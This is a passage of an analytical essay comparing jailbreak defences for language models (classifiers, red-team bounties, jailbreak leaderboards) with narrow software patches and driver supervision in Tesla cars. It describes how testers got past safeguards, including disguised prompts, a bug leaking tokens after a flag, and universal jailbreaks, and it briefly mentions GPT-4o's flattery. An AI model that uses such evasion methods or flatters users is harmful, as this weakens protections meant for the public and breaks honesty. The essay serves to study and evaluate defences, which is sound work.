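A developer can also start from the harm it wants to prevent, without waiting for a jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry.
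2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that fit each rule.
3. The developer translates, rephrases and disguises these examples, and has a language model add new jailbreak attempts.
4. The developer trains one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

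However someone words a request, a useful answer has to contain the forbidden information, and the answer classifier can look for that. This is more like braking for any solid object than braking for flashing lights. But the classifiers cover only the subjects in their rules, so rules about chemical weapons won't stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders rewards of up to $15,000 to break it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a subject. Nobody found one that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

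An improved version for chemical weapons refused far less often than the earlier one. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It also required 23.7 percent more computation. In a test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from its training, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent.

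The researchers chose the thresholds that blocked the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset. If they used the held-out attempts to choose the thresholds, the result is somewhat inflated.

In a sample of prompts from the paid testers, each added layer of defence stopped more attacks. About 14 percent succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2 percent with the request classifier added, and 0.5 percent with the answer classifier added as well, so the answer classifier caught about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other defences.

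A classifier can also work correctly while the software around it fails. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak but had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Similarly, Waymo's remote agent overrode a car that had correctly stopped.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing revealed a weakness in the design. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, and some harmful answers look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. Particular failures prompted this fix, but Anthropic made it general by changing the classifier's input instead of adding the new jailbreaks to the training data.

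Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a first check that uses less. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the protected model's internal activity. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for flagging conversations.

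Paid testers tried to break four versions. The table lists a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a version to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Extra computing (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
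| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system increases the computing needed to run the model by less than 1 percent, assuming the earlier system increased it by about a quarter, as the 2025 version did.

Refusals fell by less. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent, but when they tested the earlier design themselves, it refused 0.073 percent of requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, the final system would refuse 5,000 and the earlier design 7,300. Some of those requests may be harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower.

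The evidence that the final system is more secure is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but the earlier system's rate predicts only three or four, so the difference could be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found eight and the earlier rate predicts about 19. However, Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards after the first two tests.

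Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the version with a small and a large classifier to answer all eight questions. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system also withstood its paid test, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours, but more skilled attackers might still find a jailbreak.

### How long expert testers need

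The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The 2026 figures below come from press coverage and a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card.

| System | Misuse tested | Time to a universal jailbreak |
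|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Later of the two systems | Biological | Over 7 hours, using a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its release in 2026 | Cyber | Within hours for some jailbreaks |

The roughly fortyfold increase between the first two systems is the best evidence that repeated patching can make attacks harder. But the institute also credits better safety training and extra monitoring, including Constitutional Classifiers. It didn't name the two systems, so they may come from different companies, which could explain part of the increase.

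Despite the greater effort required, the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The protection is also uneven. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of testers, said in a talk that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). We would expect this from classifiers that cover one subject at a time. More capable models aren't automatically safer. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the developer's effort matters most.

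The Decoder reported that in the GPT-5.5 test, the institute's jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI blocked the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If the institute was right, the patches stopped particular jailbreaks without removing the weakness they shared.

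The 2026 times don't show that jailbreaks are continuing to take longer to develop, but they aren't directly comparable with the earlier times because they concern cyberattacks rather than biology. Attackers' tools have also improved, and if attacks and defences improve at the same pace, the number of hours stays the same. In February 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

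### What an attacker has to spend

Patching works best against jailbreaks that are already public. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 published techniques. It ran 1,500 attacks on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The results appear in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026):

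| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 therefore withstood every attack in this test, although government experts had broken it in every round before its release. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI combined published techniques, while the institute's experts can develop new ones, and OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks those experts reported. Someone who can only copy attacks from the internet would probably fail to break GPT-5.6, but a skilled team can still break it. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and an attacker can also switch to a weaker model.

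A partial defence can still make a task with many steps much harder to complete. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the attacker has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because it works on most of them at once, so defenders worry about it more than about a single lucky answer.

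Some jailbreaks also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent on a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but only 49 and 32 percent when Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises that had evaded the earlier classifiers. An attacker who isn't an expert may not notice the errors. But the gap between 49 and 32 percent suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

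Delaying attackers is useful even if the safeguards eventually fail, because it gives society time to prepare. The UK institute calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when defenders learn of a dangerous capability to when attackers can use it in practice. The argument for delay applies only to models that the developer runs on its own computers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't patch the copies, and users can switch off any classifier that came with them.

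### Why a fixed test flatters the defence

Success rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. A developer that blocks 950 of 1,000 known jailbreaks scores 95 percent, but an attacker can use one of the remaining 50 every time or invent a new one.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests the model fails to refuse fell by almost 80 percent. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods, which could make it more general than a series of patches. How well the result predicts Astra's resistance to new attacks depends on whether the tests resemble the jailbreaks used in training, and on whether anyone designed the test jailbreaks specifically to beat Astra.

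The research papers have the same problem to different degrees. Peng and colleagues chose their altered jailbreaks in advance, so nobody adjusted them after seeing how the new classifier behaved. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers using the weights that worked best on the test data, though equal weights did almost as well. Sharma and colleagues caution that they tested their improved classifiers on old jailbreak attempts from people who had been attacking the prototype.

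Real attackers can adjust to defences. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders have broken some apparently strong defences within hours of release, and that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may learn to exploit it. A drop in reported jailbreaks after a patch is ambiguous, because attackers may have given up or found a method the developer hasn't noticed.

A better way to test a patch would be to give one team the unpatched version and an equally skilled team the patched version, with the same tools and time limit. Neither team should have seen the original jailbreak. If both take about six hours to find a jailbreak, the patch blocked little beyond the original one. If the team with the patched version takes 60 hours instead, the developer has probably fixed something that many jailbreaks relied on.

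The number of hours would not measure how much harm a successful jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard. With both measures, a developer could tell whether its patches had made the most harmful jailbreaks harder to find or only the minor ones.

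## How much risk a narrow fix can remove

How much a patch for fire engines at night can help depends on how much of the total risk comes from fire engines at night. Both safeguards have to fail for the car to crash, so adding up the risk over every kind of situation, weighted by exposure (how often the car meets it), gives the total:

total crash risk = sum over all situations of (exposure × chance the system fails × chance the driver then fails too)

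A patch lowers one term of this sum. Better supervision lowers the driver's chance of failing in every term.

Safety engineers use similar models. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), by de Gelder and colleagues, multiplies exposure, severity and controllability for each class of scenario, following ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics. Controllability roughly corresponds to the driver's chance of avoiding the crash. De Gelder and colleagues object that exposure depends partly on the automated system. For example, a car that slows early gets into fewer dangerous situations, and owners may use a system more once they like it.

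### Sixteen crashes out of 143

Crash counts make the model usable even though nobody has published the three factors separately. In each recorded crash, the car met a situation and both safeguards failed, so a situation's share of crashes estimates its share of the sum.

NHTSA examined sixteen crashes into first-responder and road-maintenance vehicles. Its later review found 143 frontal-plane crashes among those with detailed data, and sixteen is about 11 percent of that number. The table shows what different fixes would achieve under assumed effect sizes.

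| Assumed effect | Crashes left out of 143 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A patch halves the emergency and roadwork crashes | 135 | 5.6% |
| A patch prevents all of them | 127 | 11.2% |
| Driver failure falls by 10 percent everywhere | about 129 | 10% |
| The halving patch and the 10 percent improvement together | about 122 | 15% |

Even a perfect patch would therefore reduce risk only slightly more than a modest improvement in supervision. The benefits of the two largely add together, so a company has little reason to choose between them unless both require the same engineers.

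The 11 percent is approximate because the two counts come from different reviews. The sixteen crashes happened between January 2018 and January 2022, while the 143 include crashes up to August 2022. Two more emergency-scene crashes between those end dates would raise the share to 12.6 percent. NHTSA says the frontal category includes the first-responder crashes that prompted its investigation, but did not confirm that all sixteen are in it.

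The choice of total matters more. The detailed review also counted 53 skids and 55 crashes after accidental overrides, for 251 crashes in all. The halving patch removes only 3.2 percent of that total. The supervision fix also loses some of its effect, since even an alert driver can do little once a car is skidding. If it helps with all the crashes except the skids, it removes 7.9 percent, about two and a half times as much as the patch.

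Counting injuries instead of crashes favours the patch. NHTSA's 2022 summary lists 15 injuries and one death in the emergency and roadwork crashes, compared with 49 injuries and ten deaths in the 143 frontal crashes. If both reviews counted injuries in the same way, the emergency and roadwork crashes account for about 31 percent of injuries. Halving those crashes would then prevent about 15 percent of injuries, compared with 10 percent from better supervision. The patch would also prevent about 5 percent of deaths, but that estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single death.

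Tesla also released the emergency-light patch almost 27 months before it filed the supervision recall. If crashes happen at a steady pace and both fixes work as assumed, the recall's 10 percent reduction will not have prevented more crashes in total than the patch until autumn 2026, about five years after the patch. A narrow fix can therefore prevent more crashes than a general one for years because it is ready sooner.

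### When drivers rely on the patch

This arithmetic holds the driver's behaviour fixed. If the patch leads drivers to watch the road less, their chance of failing may rise in every situation, including those the patch doesn't cover. The halving patch leaves 135 of 143 crashes, so a rise of about 5.9 percent in driver failure (143/135) would cancel the gain. A driver who used to miss 20 of every 1,000 hazards that the car fails to handle would then miss about 21.

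If drivers relax only near emergency lights, by contrast, driver failure at those scenes would have to double to cancel the patch's benefit. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what drivers notice. Many owners will rarely see their car slow for a police car, and may learn nothing from it about the car's general ability. They are much more likely to notice a new software version that drives better all day. The reliance effect may therefore be larger for a general improvement in perception than for a patch, although the general improvement also has more benefit to lose.

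Laboratory research supports the basic mechanism. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Studies on real roads show that drivers pay less attention as they get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, followed ten people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). This increase came from familiarity, so it can't be used to estimate how much disengagement an update would add.

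A second Volvo study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), comes closer. It followed 29 volunteers who each had a car for four weeks, during a period when Volvo released two software updates. One group drove before either update, another after an improvement to lane centring, and the last after a further change to the attention reminders. Distraction while using the system rose over the month in the first two groups. It stayed level in the last group, but those drivers were still distracted more than 30 percent of the time they used the system. The researchers could not attribute the differences to the software, and they had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways.

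*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with Tesla owners that found complacency with Autopilot, such as driving 44 miles without looking up, but not with FSD Beta. FSD Beta may have kept its users alert by making more mistakes. If so, those users should have become less attentive as FSD improved. Interviews can't establish how common complacency is.

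*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports that studies disagree about how a system's reliability affects the way people take over from it. One online study found that people were more willing to take over from unreliable automation. Another found abrupt steering both with a system that was reliable and gave good explanations and with one that was unreliable and did not give good ones.

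None of this work measures how a scenario-specific patch affects drivers. Studies of 10 or 29 people would also be far too small to detect a 5.9 percent rise. The reliance effect could cancel the benefit of the emergency-light update, but nobody has shown that it did.

### The long tail of rare situations

Emergency scenes were a good target for a patch because this one recognisable situation accounted for about a ninth of the frontal crashes. The next patch may address a smaller share. NHTSA's crash table doesn't break down the other 127 frontal crashes by what the car hit, so they could consist of a few common types or many rare ones.

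Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The developer tests the car for a billion miles and fixes every surprise that comes up.

- If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up once in 100 million miles. The developer sees every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all.
- If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles. The developer sees only about 1 percent of them. After all those fixes, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

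In both cases, the car is equally dangerous at the start and the developer does the same amount of driving. Koopman calls the huge number of rare situations in the second case a heavy or long tail. He argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that such a tail could prevent a "drive/fail/fix" process from ever making a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to recognise unfamiliar situations so that it can respond cautiously.

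Koopman's example leaves out general fixes because he assumes that each fix covers only one kind of surprise. In his 2018 slides, he also put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" because the real shape was unknown. By 2026 he was more confident, writing that the world contains too many unusual situations to catch them all, and that the question is whether people can accept the risk from those that remain.

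In a Level 2 car, the driver has to deal with the risk that a narrow fix doesn't remove. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) explains that the human is responsible for unknown scenarios at every level up to Level 2. This is the strongest reason to improve supervision.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can estimate how much of the tail is still missing from its records. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Applied to failures, the Good-Turing estimate is:

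chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of failures recorded

To see why, we can pick one failure at random from the records and treat it as if it hasn't happened yet. It would be a surprise only if no other recorded failure were of the same type. The chance of picking such a failure is the number of types seen only once, divided by the total number of failures.

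The two fleets in this example are invented:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded | 40 | 40 |
| Types seen repeatedly | Emergency vehicles (12), crossing lorries (8), stationary queues (6), fallen loads (4) | Emergency vehicles (12) |
| Types seen exactly once | 10 | 28 |
| Estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type | 25% | 70% |

In both fleets, a perfect patch for emergency vehicles would remove roughly 30 percent of failures. Fleet A's engineers could raise the total to about 75 percent with three more patches. Fleet B's engineers would gain almost nothing from 28 more patches, because each would address what was probably a rare event that won't recur soon. They need a general fix or better supervision.

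The answer depends on what counts as a type of failure. More failures will look new if "fire engine at night" and "police car at night" are separate types than if both are "stopped vehicle". In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest the practical definition that a failure is new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it. Under that definition, a general fix makes more future failures count as known.

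If a developer checks the estimate every day and stops testing at the first good result, that result may be due to luck. To avoid this, Li and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new failure, which remains valid however often the developer checks.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types. When they drew sessions at random, the chance of meeting a new type of failure started at about 15 percent per session and fell slowly to below 10 percent. With accurate labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10 percent.

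Every failure is new at the start of testing, so 15 percent is also roughly the overall failure rate. When the chance of a new type has fallen to 10 percent, about two-thirds of failures are still of a type the developer hasn't seen. That looks much more like fleet B than fleet A, although defining the types more broadly would have made it look less extreme.

A model may also fail to handle a situation that appears only once in its training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to situations that appear in the data too rarely for a model to handle them reliably. After one video of an overturned caravan, caravans no longer count as unseen objects, but one video probably isn't enough to train a car to brake for them.

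Tesla could apply these methods to its own records of crashes and near misses, but outsiders can't because they don't know the type of every failure.

### Why attackers change the calculation

This calculation works for roads because how often a hazard appears doesn't depend on which hazards the car handles badly. If Tesla fixes its response to fire engines, broken-down lorries do not become more common. With jailbreaks, attackers who find one method blocked switch to another, which increases exposure to every remaining weakness.

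Against a determined attacker, the quickest remaining method matters more than the total across all methods. For example, a hypothetical chatbot has three weaknesses, which take one hour, two hours and 30 hours to exploit. Patching the one-hour weakness raises the attacker's time to only two hours, even if most recorded attacks used that weakness. Patching the two-hour weakness as well raises the time to 30 hours. A general fix that tripled the time for all three weaknesses would raise the attacker's time from one hour to only three.

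Narrow patches can therefore work very well against attackers who have few easy methods. If the chatbot instead has 50 weaknesses that each take an attacker two hours, patching 49 of them leaves the attacker's time at two hours, assuming the last one is as easy to find as the others. The general fix would raise that time to six hours. A long tail is worse with attackers than on the road, where removing 49 of 50 equally common hazards would eliminate 98 percent of the risk.

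Real attackers fall somewhere between these two models, because many can only copy published jailbreaks, which a developer can block. But once an expert publishes a new jailbreak, thousands of people who couldn't have found it themselves can use it the same day, whereas one driver's crash doesn't make other drivers more likely to crash the same way.

The Good-Turing estimate also becomes unreliable because it assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones, and attackers change the mix in response to each patch. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testing and real use only when the developer knows how large the difference is. A developer's records are also likely to over-represent the jailbreak methods it can already detect. Both problems make new types of jailbreak more common than the estimate suggests.

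Language models also have faults that no attacker is looking for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. The sum works well for these faults, because fixing a model's answers on one subject doesn't lead people to ask more questions about another.

### Comparing roads and language models

Carmakers and language-model developers can both send out a fix quickly, but language-model developers can do it faster. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, while Tesla's 2023 remedy took more than three months to reach 90 percent of the recalled cars.

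The larger difference is in testing. A developer can quickly run thousands of known jailbreaks against a corrected model. Koopman estimated that road-testing a car with one critical mishap every 100 million miles would take about a billion miles, or some 25 round trips on every road in the world. Simulation is quicker, but he pointed out that it tests only situations someone has thought of. Fast testing also helps attackers, who can try a new wording on a model in seconds and see at once whether it worked.

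Reporting is incomplete in both fields, in different ways. A serious crash usually leaves damage and a police report, and manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the public may learn little from those reports. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the crashes in federal filings and questioned how much anyone can learn from the redacted records. Tesla doesn't know about every crash either. According to NHTSA, a car can send its data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and the agency found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of from this data.

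A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can record whole conversations, but a successful jailbreak may look like any other exchange, and the person who found it has good reason not to report it. Jailbreak data may therefore be missing the most effective attacks, whereas the failures missing from road data are often minor crashes.

The comparison is most misleading about the supervising human. A Tesla driver wants to avoid a crash, so making the driver more attentive helps in every scenario, but someone attempting a jailbreak wants the model to fail, and no warning will make that person help prevent it. Safety classifiers do part of the supervising instead. Their checks don't become less thorough as the model improves, so the reliance effect has no direct equivalent for them. The effect can still occur with ordinary mistakes, if users check a chatbot's answers less carefully as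 those answers get better.

Driver monitoring resembles jailbreak defence more than obstacle detection, because drivers adapt to it. For a month, IIHS followed 14 people new to Autopilot as they drove a 2020 Model 3 that checked attention only through the steering wheel. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 percent, because the drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have seen a large improvement, even though the drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a reminder.

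These drivers affect the model much as jailbreakers do, although they were not trying to defeat a safety system in the same way. Some will find the easiest behaviour that satisfies the check, so blocking one trick, such as a weight on the wheel, may only lead them to another. A fix for supervision may therefore reduce driver failure by less than early tests suggest, which weakens the assumption of a steady 10 percent improvement.

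**The harm from a single failure** also differs between cars and chatbots. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that a language model may produce nonsense, but a self-driving car can kill. This comparison is fair for ordinary errors, which a chatbot's user can often notice and ignore, but misleading for the jailbreaks that worry developers most. A crash mainly endangers the people nearby. Most jailbreaks harm nobody, but one that gave a capable group usable instructions for a chemical weapon could harm far more people than any crash.

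The road model can account for severity by weighting a fatal crash more heavily than a dented bumper. The weights are harder to choose for jailbreaks, because the worst outcome may never have happened. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. If an event too rare to show up in testing can do unlimited damage, no number of tests can set an upper bound on the expected harm.
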